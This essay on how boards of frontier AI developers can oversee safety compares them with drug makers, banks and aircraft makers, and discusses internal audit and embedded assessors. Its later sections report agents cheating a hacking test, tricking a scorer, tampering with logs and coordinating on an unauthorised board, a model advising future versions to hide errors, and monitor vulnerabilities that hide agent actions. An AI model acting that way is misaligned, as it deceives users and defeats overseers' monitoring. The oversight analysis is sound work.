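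In its November proposal, OpenAI applies the same principle to whole models, saying that developers should show their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. But Sean Heelan, a critic quoted by thezvi, described OpenAI's position in practice as "training must go ahead, and we will try to minimise incidents". He thinks the public expects a guarantee, before any such training begins, that AI agents will not interfere with other people's systems.

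Putting the burden on developers can also block harmless models. If the board in the earlier example wanted the risk after a pass to be below 1 in 1,000, the test would have to catch more than 99 percent of dangerous models. A test that caught 90 out of 100 deliberately flawed models would fall well short of that, and a test that the model may recognise is unlikely to do better. A board that adopts such a limit should expect to refuse many releases, including some harmless ones.

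## Whether the costs are higher than in other technical industries

For decades, drug makers have had to show a regulator that a new drug works and is acceptably safe before they can sell it. Most of their outside directors could not judge that evidence for themselves. If boards can oversee drug makers anyway, frontier AI research may be hard for outside directors to understand, but no harder than research in some other technical industries.

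### The sceptic's case

Directors of drug makers are rarely pharmacologists, few bank directors could build a risk model, and most directors of aircraft makers have never designed a wing. These directors appoint managers, ask whether the company followed a sound process, and notice when managers' answers are inconsistent from one month to the next. Boards have always relied on reports, and Delaware law protects directors who do so in good faith. OpenAI compares well with these other companies in technical expertise, since two members of its Safety and Security Committee have done machine learning research.

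Some checks are also easier in AI than in other technical industries. Directors can try a new model themselves during a lunch break, which they could not sensibly do with a cancer drug. Evaluators can rerun a test overnight and keep a transcript of everything the model did, whereas a clinical trial takes years and nobody can repeat it on the same patients.

The best-known failures to inform OpenAI's board, over ChatGPT's launch and the approvals for GPT-4, had little to do with technology. On this view, AI developers need honest managers, a reporting system and directors who ask questions, just as any other company does.

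The sceptic is right about a good deal of this. The table compares the industries on the five sources of cost.

| Source of cost | Drug makers | Banks | Aircraft makers | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Pharmacology and trial statistics | Pricing and risk models | Engineering and certification rules | Elicitation and reading training runs |
| Speed | Years per drug, and the molecule stays the same | Positions change by the minute, kinds of risk more slowly | Years per design, though factory faults can appear any day | New models within weeks, and behaviour can change during training |
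| Unpublished tests | A regulator reviews the trial data | Supervisors can inspect models and positions | A regulator certifies the design, partly through company staff | No comparable approval before release |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets | Confidential clients and trades | Trade secrets and some defence work | Compartments around weights and methods |
| Disputed evidence | Measures of success fixed before the trial | Forecast losses compared with actual ones | Accepted limits on failure rates | No settled standard, and the model may recognise the test |

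### Drug makers and the meaning of a result

Before a drug trial starts, the company writes down what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. In many large trials, an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians sees how each group of patients is doing, which the company's staff do not, and can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is causing harm. The US Food and Drug Administration then examines data on individual patients as well as the company's summary. A director who knows no pharmacology can therefore ask whether the drug met the goal set beforehand, and people outside the company will check the answer.

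The case of the drug maker Clovis Oncology shows the value and limits of such a rule. Its trial of the lung cancer drug Roci used RECIST, a common protocol under which a tumour that shrank on one scan counted as a response only if a later scan confirmed the shrinkage (Goodwin, 2019). If the first scan showed shrinkage in 60 of 100 patients and the later scan confirmed it in 35 of them, the response rate would be 35 percent.

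Clovis's shareholders alleged that the company had reported unconfirmed responses and that the directors knew it should not have. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the case proceed because, if the allegations were true, the directors had ignored signs that Clovis was breaking its own protocol. According to WilmerHale's *Another Reminder From Delaware About the Duty of Oversight* (2019), the court could reasonably infer that the board knew the trial used RECIST and that RECIST allows only confirmed responses.

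Endpoints News' *Court green-lights Clovis case after detailing evidence the board ‘ignored red flags’* describes a board of experts that included biotech entrepreneurs and a Harvard professor, which supports the sceptic's view that appointing scientists does not guarantee oversight. But RECIST was already a settled rule for which responses counted, so any director who knew it could have recognised the wrong figure. METR also has a usual rule for counting a model's cheating, but that rule did not settle the result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

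Evidence about drugs also has gaps. A side effect that harms 1 patient in 10,000 has about a 74 percent chance of never appearing in a trial of 3,000 people (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Companies and regulators therefore continue to monitor a drug after approval, and because the molecule stays the same, every additional patient adds to the evidence. Developers replace AI models sooner, so evidence about each model has less time to build up.

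### Banks and the London Whale

Banks offer the closest comparison for speed. They manage it partly with models that estimate how much they could lose, often using a measure called value at risk. A bank that reports a one-day value at risk of $100 million at the 99 percent level predicts that it will lose more than this on about 1 trading day in 100. Over a year of 250 trading days, that means two or three such losses. International banking rules treat ten or more as a sign that the model is wrong, because a sound model would produce that many in fewer than 1 year in 1,000. A director can apply this test by counting the losses, without understanding how the model works.

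In April 2011, US regulators also issued guidance that models should be validated by people who had not built them. Within a year, such a review failed at JPMorgan Chase. Traders in the bank's chief investment office held such large positions in credit derivatives (contracts that pay out when borrowers default) that rivals called one trader the London Whale. In January 2012 the bank's reviewers approved a new model that roughly halved the office's reported value at risk. The bank later found that staff had been copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved that formula's result.

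The positions lost $6.2 billion. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that Senate investigators blamed executives for missing many warning signs and accused the bank of trying to hide the losses from regulators and the public. They also criticised the bank's federal regulator for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades. *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate report on the investor site Insider Monkey, reports that the bank withdrew the model in May 2012 but four months later made another revision that cut its overall value at risk by 20 percent. If this is right, the bank still wanted lower risk figures after the scandal.

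The risk committee of JPMorgan's board had three members at the time: the head of an industrial group, the president of a family investment firm and the president of the American Museum of Natural History. In the first three months of 2012, the office's portfolio roughly tripled in size while the new model made its risk look smaller. A credit specialist might have asked better questions, but anyone who knew both facts could have asked how that was possible. The bank's own review found that managers had not brought the problems to the committee in time.

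So an independent check inside the company can fail, and a regulator can miss the failure. JPMorgan still learned within months that the figures were wrong, because the losses were measurable in dollars. A new value-at-risk model also has no record to judge it by until it has been used for a while. That weakness lasts longer in AI, where each new model starts with a short record and the most important failures may never have happened before.

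### What Boeing's directors did not hear

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from one sensor. In 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge over the aircraft's certification. Prosecutors said two Boeing technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about when the software could act.

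Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors, and a Delaware judge let the main claim proceed in September 2021. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that managers were not regularly required to report safety problems to directors. They also alleged that managers received safety complaints from employees but did not pass them on to the board. Directors would not have needed to understand aerodynamics to fix any of the alleged problems.

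*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes the new safety oversight structure that came with Boeing's $237.5 million settlement. A new Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, about once every six weeks. Boeing aimed to tell the board or the committee about significant safety incidents within 24 hours where practicable, and the board discussed safety at every meeting.

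In January 2024 a panel called a door plug nevertheless blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to open the plug and repair some rivets, then closed it without putting the bolts back or inspecting the work. Boeing had no record of the removal, so no report to the committee could have mentioned the missing bolts.

The directors had some hints of a wider problem. They received a 2023 report that employees were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete and that efforts to stop this had not yet meaningfully helped. Two annual reports mentioned letters of investigation from the FAA, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew exactly what the letters were about. Information evidently gets lost on its way to directors at aircraft makers too, as it does when an AI evaluation result passes through several summaries.

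The FAA grounded 171 aircraft, and within days Boeing sent airlines instructions for inspecting them. Boeing had an advantage that an AI developer lacks, because inspecting an aircraft does not change whether a bolt is missing, while an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested.

### Theranos and the questions nobody pressed

Theranos is harder to reconcile with the view that AI is unusual, because it combined a secret technology, an eminent outside board and very little outside checking. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 and claimed that it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. By 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. Its directors at various times included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defence secretary and several retired military commanders. Two directors had medical backgrounds, but the board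 had far more experience of government than of running a diagnostic laboratory.

Theranos's own device performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests the company offered patients. Theranos ran the others on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified, or sent them to outside laboratories. It published almost nothing that scientists could examine, and the FDA did not routinely review tests that a laboratory developed for its own use. The Wall Street Journal began to expose the fraud in October 2015, when it reported on the device. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

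The Theranos directors were ignorant partly because the facts were hard to learn. Most could not judge the chemistry, the company guarded its methods as trade secrets, and directors who received false assurances would have had to spend time and money to discover that they were false. Holmes also held nearly all the votes, so even a fully informed board would have struggled to remove her, though its members could have resigned and said why.

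Other information was easy to get. Shultz's grandson Tyler worked at Theranos, saw its quality checks fail and told his grandfather, who believed Holmes instead. A director could have asked which machines ran the tests, or had volunteers give blood to Theranos and two other laboratories on the same day. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York ran a similar comparison with 60 healthy adults in 2015. Without access to the device or confidential information about it, they found that Theranos flagged results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as the other two services.

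Directors could have uncovered so much with simple questions that the case supports the sceptic, and a frontier developer's board could fail in the same way. But the comparison is limited because a blood result is easier to check than a model's behaviour. A director who doubts a cholesterol reading can have another laboratory test the same blood and compare the answers. If the question is whether a model would sabotage its monitors when it believes nobody is watching, a second team of evaluators can run more tests, but the model may recognise those tests too.

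### What Delaware courts expect

Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a company under the Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 Delaware case. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that the directors made mistakes. In recent cases, courts have applied the same test to makers of ice cream, cancer drugs and aircraft, which gives some support to sceptics who doubt that frontier AI is harder for directors to understand than other technical industries.

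The ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries had an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in early 2015, and three people died. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce. The American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* recounts that managers had received test reports of listeria in some plants, but the board's minutes showed "no board-level discussion" of them.

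A lower court had dismissed the case because the board did receive reports on the company's operations, according to JD Supra. The Supreme Court reversed because general reports were no substitute for a system for informing the directors about food safety. The defendants also argued that government inspections made such a system unnecessary. The court rejected this because complying with regulations does not mean that the board itself monitors safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). Directors must make a good faith effort to have a system, but they have wide discretion over its design and are not required to understand microbiology.

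After the door plug blew out, shareholders argued that Boeing's directors had ignored dozens of red flags, and devoted 95 pages to reports the board had received. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She reasoned that treating every report of a risk as a red flag would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Many of the warnings were general, and others concerned problems unrelated to the door plug. She wrote, quoting the Clovis decision, that the law "does not demand omniscience". Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose law firm acted for defendants in the case, emphasise the deference the decision gives to directors.

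Zurn also separates a company's compliance with the law from its business risks, on which courts rarely second-guess directors. Few laws set out how safe an AI model has to be, so if a board approved a release because it misread an evaluation, a court might treat the approval as a poor business judgment. A report that the company was breaking California's SB 53 would more clearly concern legal compliance.

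These cases set a legal minimum for obtaining information and paying attention to it. Directors can meet that minimum without mastering the subject, so the cases are little evidence of how hard the information is to understand. OpenAI's safety committee would probably satisfy the part of Marchand that requires a reporting system, even if its members could not tell whether a test had drawn out a model's full ability.

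### Which costs are unusual

Directors in every industry depend on people with skills they lack. Reading a training run takes experience, but so does judging a clinical trial or a credit portfolio. Secrecy is also common elsewhere, and US defence contractors go further than most AI developers by formally excluding some directors from classified work. Other industries have unpublished test results too, but those of AI developers are harder for a director to check, mainly because no regulator reviews them as the FDA reviews trial data. A new law could require such a review.

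The speed of change is a problem for directors in other technical industries too, but it is worse in AI. Directors of drug and aircraft makers usually have years to learn about a product before it reaches customers. A bank's positions can change faster than any AI model, but a loan or a derivative does not gain new abilities. A director of an AI company may have only weeks to learn what a new model can do, and may then find that the old limits and tests no longer suit it.

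A model may recognize a test and behave differently during it, without anyone at its developer having intended this or knowing about it. Other technical industries have no close counterpart, though Volkswagen's diesel cars come near. Their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution while the test lasted, and engineers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. But people at Volkswagen had written that software, so a board could in principle have found out by asking them. Traders who hide losses from an auditor also know what they are doing and can confess.

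The lack of a settled standard of proof is also unusual, at least among companies whose products could do so much damage, but it may have more to do with the industry's youth than with the technology. Congress did not require US drug makers to prove that new drugs worked until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. A drug company director in 1955 had no agreed standard of effectiveness to apply either.

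This ranking could be wrong, because it rests on a handful of cases, most of them famous failures. The first unusual cost would shrink if evaluators reliably found dangerous tendencies that researchers had secretly planted in models, even in models that could recognise tests. The second would become as ordinary as it is in drug trials, which follow a set protocol, if developers, regulators and critics agreed in advance on the evidence a release requires and kept to the agreement when a model failed. Speed would rank first if AI systems took over most AI research and progress accelerated as Christiano fears.

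The sceptic could also be entirely right. California's lawsuit may make OpenAI's board papers public. If they show that the directors received clear warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and that nobody asked about them, the failure would look much like Blue Bell's.

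## What outside assessors, internal audit and committee staff can supply

Directors who never receive a warning, or who cannot judge it, need help from people with the time and skill to investigate who do not answer to the managers. Internal auditors are usually company employees, but they report to the board. Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside the company with access to its staff, systems and unreleased models. Committee staff would work only for the directors. None of these people can help directors who receive a clear warning and ignore it.

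| | Internal audit | Embedded assessors | Committee staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of information cost it mainly lowers | Obtaining and checking | Checking, and understanding technical results | Understanding and updating |
| To whom it reports | The board, usually its audit committee | The company and the public; a board committee may also read the reports | The committee |
| Who can edit its findings | Nobody in principle, though managers may put pressure on auditors | The company can redact what the public sees | Nobody in management, if the committee hires and pays the staff |

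### Internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argues for the oldest of these arrangements. He uses "internal audit" to mean a team, independent of senior management, that evaluates whether a company's risk management and controls work. Internal auditors often call such a team the board's "eyes and ears".

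Usually, the people who build a product manage its risks, and a separate risk team helps and challenges them. Auditors, who take no part in building the product, examine how well both groups manage risk. If a chief risk officer told the board that a model's risk was low, the head of audit would tell the board whether the officer's method could have detected a high risk.

Schuett suggests several tasks for auditors at a frontier developer:

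- They could examine how staff choose which evaluations to run, and find out what other developers test for.
- They could try to predict later evaluation results from earlier ones, which would show managers how far to trust the tests.
- They could sit in on discussions of results and challenge researchers who play down a bad one.
- They could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its own safety framework.
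- They could receive reports from employees who fear their managers. Because the auditors are inside the company, an employee could tell them secrets that would be dangerous to publish.

Much of this work requires little knowledge of machine learning. Helen Toner needed none to check what she had been told about the GPT-4 approvals, and an auditor would routinely ask for documentation of such approvals. An auditor could also have asked OpenAI for the record of the yearly review that its Preparedness Framework requires. Schuett says it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed in OpenAI's 2023 crisis.

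*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical choices a company faces. One is what its auditors should examine, which affects how long their findings stay useful.

| What the auditors examine | Example of a question | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do its safeguards reliably block harmful answers? | Quickly | High |
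| The systems around the model | Does the monitoring record what agents do? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Does a warning reach someone who can stop a release? | Slowly | Low |

The cheapest audits stay valid the longest but give directors the least direct evidence of what a model can do. They can still uncover serious problems. An auditor who didn't know how any model worked could have asked for a list of what OpenAI's monitors covered and found that the hacking tests were missing.

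Gomez and colleagues recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an auditor who examined one model a year would miss about two in three. A company might review its reporting lines once a year, its monitoring every quarter, and its evaluations for each major model.

Auditors also need access to sensitive information. Policies and organisation charts show how a company is supposed to work. Interviews and incident records give a better idea of how it works in practice, and logs, code and evaluation results let auditors check this directly. More access makes the audit more reliable but also makes a leak more likely. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of clearance, limiting how long they have access, or letting them read the most sensitive material only in a secure room.

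One recommended way to staff internal audit is to combine insiders and outsiders. A chief audit executive employed by the company would lead the work and could see the most sensitive material. This executive would bring in outside specialists where the company's own auditors lacked the skill. A fully outsourced team would look more independent, but the company would have to show its secrets to more outsiders.

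Internal auditors may not know enough about AI to do this work well. Internal audit has traditionally focused on finances, and Schuett concedes that few candidates know both auditing and AI. An auditor might confirm that staff ran all 40 planned tests and signed every form, without noticing that the most important test was far too easy. The audit would then make directors more confident in a bad result. Schuett recommends teaching auditors about AI and teaching evaluators to audit, but either kind of training will take more than a few weeks.

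Internal auditors may also side with management. Schuett cites considerable research on their difficulty staying independent, because senior managers find informal ways to influence them. The auditors see the managers every day and the directors perhaps once a month. Having the board alone appoint, pay and dismiss the head of audit would help, but an auditor who hopes for a later job in research would still have a reason to please the head of research. Schuett therefore wants outside assessors as well.

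Internal audit also slows work down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors could have delayed the release by weeks or months if they had found flaws in its methods. He thinks such a delay would be worthwhile for society and possibly for the company.

When Schuett wrote, public information suggested that no frontier developer had an internal audit function. Internal audit is now standard at listed companies, so Anthropic's stock market listing is a reason to expect it to have one. But a traditional audit team might check a company's revenue figures thoroughly without ever examining its model evaluations.

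### The September pledges

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely, shortly before release. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives another example. OpenAI reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users.

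METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, at Anthropic. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies also gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and could disclose non-public information only with the companies' approval.

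In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Amodei's commitment was to an ongoing arrangement. Anthropic had a head start because it had hosted the March pilot, but that pilot involved one person testing one system for three weeks, which is much less than permanent access. The value of the pledge depends on the terms Anthropic gives its assessors.

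Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, identify seven questions that a company and its assessors must settle. The table compares their recommendations with the terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo in November.

| Question | Recommendation | OpenAI's terms for Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and model alignment | Whether models try to subvert their alignment and controls |
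| How do they get information? | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Relevant code, data, training records and model versions, but only staff whom OpenAI selects |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Four months |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | During agreed periods |
| What protects both sides? | Terms agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection | Terms agreed in advance; OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
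| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, over which they keep editorial control | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior safety manager, then the board or a similar body, and eventually the government | OpenAI's safety committee may read the full reports and talk to the assessors |

Some of the differences are reasonable in a pilot. A company that has never had six outsiders working on its premises may want to begin with four months. The restrictions on staff contact are harder to defend, because they limit what the assessors can learn in the time they have.

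### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16 in a post called *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In the post, it promises assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", a phrase ITPro quotes.

Apollo's team of six has to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The same claims could appear in a safety case, so a director who has read it would know which of them Apollo's findings put in doubt.

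METR planned to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and to choose for itself what to investigate within it. METR and OpenAI were still discussing a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce, a research laboratory, examines whether the safety evaluations that OpenAI runs after training are sufficient. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study may be the most useful to directors, who need to know whether a bad result changes anyone's decision.

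Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is much like a technical contractor's. thezvi makes the same comparison, but also relays a report that Goodfire rejected OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire. METR and Transluce take no payment, though they may accept free computing or model use. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. An unpaid assessor has one less reason to please the company, but still needs the company to invite it back.

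#### What the company can keep back

Apollo's terms distinguish between what its researchers may see, whom they may ask and what they may publish. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI removes evidence from a public report, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to information from conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo can publish this if it verifies the claim independently, for instance from the training records, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This protects the company from hearsay, but a warning that nobody wrote down may never become public.

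Directors do not depend on the public version, so which staff Apollo speaks to matters more to them than redaction. Suppose 100 employees work on the models Apollo is studying, 5 of them know about a problem, and Apollo speaks to 10. A random choice of 10 has a 42 percent chance of including at least one who knows about the problem. If a manager who wants to avoid the subject picks them, the chance may be zero. Apollo may suggest names, but it has to know whom to suggest, and it must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through the company.

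#### The complaint and the reply

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that many AI researchers considered the assessors' access far short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. The magazine, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and gives each assessor different terms. Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

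thezvi agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, but considers the assessors credible and their questions valuable. He also notices that OpenAI linked the programme to an agreement with the White House and did not mention the pledge, which he reads as a possible retreat.

OpenAI responds that this is a first phase. It says it will publish reports and arrange further embedded assessments, and that different questions need different kinds of access. That is a fair reply if the second phase brings wider access. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step, although in September it argued that meaningful external testing requires the same access an employee has.

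An earlier pilot gives some reason for optimism about what outside assessors can find, but also some concern about the terms of their access. Between July 21 and August 11, two researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, one from each, tested the system with which OpenAI monitors its agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on devices that never left the premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

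OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. A committee that read "all vulnerabilities fixed" would have only the company's word for it, and could check this by asking the same two evaluators to repeat their attacks.

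#### Whether any assessor reports to the board

According to Infobae, OpenAI says its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will have access to full reports and can talk directly with the assessors. This is better than a manager's summary, but it doesn't require assessors to bring bad news to the directors without being asked, as a reporting duty would.

Goodfire's main audience is the company's researchers, and METR's private reports in early 2026 went to the companies it assessed. Charnock and colleagues come closest to proposing a duty to report to directors, recommending that serious or unresolved concerns go to a body such as the SSC or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A committee could create that duty by requiring every assessment contract to include a private meeting with its members before managers see the final report.

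Even then, directors should not mistake a short pilot for a full audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A four-month pilot on agreed questions is presumably nearer the bottom of that scale.

### Six days with 70,000 messages

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much time checking can take, even for experts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, learned at OpenAI over a total of six days. OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice.

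They found that the agents had developed a universal cheat for their hacking test, ExploitGym, within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to trick the automated scorer into accepting cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate test environments used the same unauthorised message board. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents delegated work to one another, and that some gave up their own chance of success for the group. The attack on Hugging Face became part of the agents' research into how the scorer worked.

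This is a lot to learn in six days, and it became public within about six weeks of the attack. OpenAI's own report covered a longer period in less depth.

But the investigators could not read all of the more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three had read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had about seven seconds per item. At one minute per item, one person would need about 1,167 hours. A director who gave OpenAI 250 hours a year, and spent all of them on this reading, would need almost five years to finish.

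The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the analysis was "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

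Wijk and colleagues did not notice Sol lying to them, but were not confident they would have caught it if it had. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the agents that helped him, but he thinks future investigators will probably not be able to say the same. A director who reads such a report therefore relies partly on a model from the family the company is trying to control.

Investigators can estimate how often the AI analysis is wrong by checking a random sample. Suppose they check 200 of the AI's descriptions against the original messages and find 20 wrong. The true error rate is then probably between 7 and 15 percent, so the AI may have misdescribed between about 5,000 and 10,000 of the 70,000 items. That may be acceptable when investigators want to know whether agents shared cheats, which thousands of messages would show, but it is much less reassuring when they are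 looking for a single message in which an agent proposed attacking a hospital.

OpenAI set other limits. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure, as Charnock and colleagues point out. The investigators could, however, say how much the redactions mattered, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

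The version on Redwood's website lists June 26 to July 13 as the dates in scope, but Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the work, says OpenAI had defined the period as July 7 to 13. The warning signs in May fall outside both periods. Directors would have needed another investigation, into people and reporting lines, to learn why those warnings had not reached them.

Finding the cause of the agents' behaviour would also take longer. METR has proposed investigations that trace such behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the company's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A board can find out what happened in days, but it should expect to wait much longer to learn whether it will happen again.

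### Staff for the committee

Critics say the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are part-time and have no staff of their own. The part-time claim is well supported. Adam D'Angelo, for instance, was also chief executive of Quora when OpenAI made the committee independent, as SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reported.

The claim about staff is less certain, because the OpenAI Foundation could have hired people without announcing it. OpenAI's agreement with California also lets the committee borrow the company's employees. These employees know the systems well, but they are a poor choice for checking the work of managers who will decide their promotions.

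A small permanent staff would let the committee do much more. Five members who each give 250 hours a year provide 1,250 hours in total. Four full-time analysts who each work 1,700 hours would add 6,800. Even at $1 million a year each, the analysts would cost $4 million, about a twentieth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

Committee staff would be most useful between meetings. They could read the full results behind each summary, attend incident reviews, and tell members within a day if a model had changed enough to cast doubt on an earlier approval. They could also help a lay member prepare questions for the head of evaluations or understand why two experts disagree.

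Someone also has to track what each assessor covers. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", in which directors receive uncoordinated reports from many sources and still miss something important. OpenAI's four assessors work mainly on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None is assigned to test whether thieves could steal the model weights. A committee analyst with a list of the company's main risks and who checks each one would see that gap and could find out whether anyone else at the company covers it.

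Directors with their own staff would still depend on other people. An analyst who condenses 61 pages into two decides what to leave out, just as a manager does, though with less reason to hide bad news. Good analysts are also scarce, and the developers they would oversee can pay them more. The committee would still need a written right of access for its staff, because an analyst whom security officers keep out of a compartment can't tell the directors about the work inside it.

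### What governments ask of boards and auditors

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, asks them to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that their risk management is adequate, and the results have to reach that body. Gomez and colleagues explain that the code lets companies choose who does this work and how to organise it, so a company could use internal auditors, outsiders or both. The code also requires qualified independent evaluators to take part in testing models. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with it.

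Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It may have had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its embedded assessments, but Altman had promised those assessments more than two weeks before the signing.

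These requirements make it more likely that somebody will examine a developer and that the board will hear about it, but they do less to improve the board's understanding. A company could satisfy the European code with an accurate report that none of its directors can follow. An auditor who checks compliance with a safety framework may have no opinion on whether the framework is any good.

### Two objections to relying on information

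Toner and her fellow former director Tasha McCauley would object that giving boards better information addresses the wrong problem. In The Economist in May 2024, they wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for government regulation. If they are right, a board may learn from an assessor that a model is dangerous and approve its release anyway, because a delay would cost billions and a competitor is about to launch.

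The history of the embedded assessments gives them some support. Altman voluntarily promised employee-like access, and two months later his company offered something narrower. Anthropic also weakened its pledge to pause when it feared falling behind competitors. In both cases, the managers knew what they had promised.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied at the time that the new board had found Altman forthcoming, but that does not answer the objection about incentives. The delays that Zico Kolter described under oath answer it better, because they show that directors have sometimes made the company wait despite great commercial pressure. Nobody outside the company knows how much money these delays cost. The objection will be easier to judge when a delay is long enough to lose OpenAI a large share of its customers.

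A regulator would need the information too. California says even its subpoenas have produced little from OpenAI. A regulator would also have to find skilled staff, get access to compartmentalized research and decide whom to believe when experts disagree. It could use the same auditors and assessors, with the advantage that a company could not decline to invite them back.

Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who has warned about the limits of Anthropic's trust, argues that corporate governance cannot handle catastrophic risk. There are good reasons to agree. A board decides for one company, but a catastrophe would harm billions of people who have no say in choosing the directors. No assessor can tell the board how much risk those people would accept, and the board cannot stop a competitor from building a model it has refused to build.

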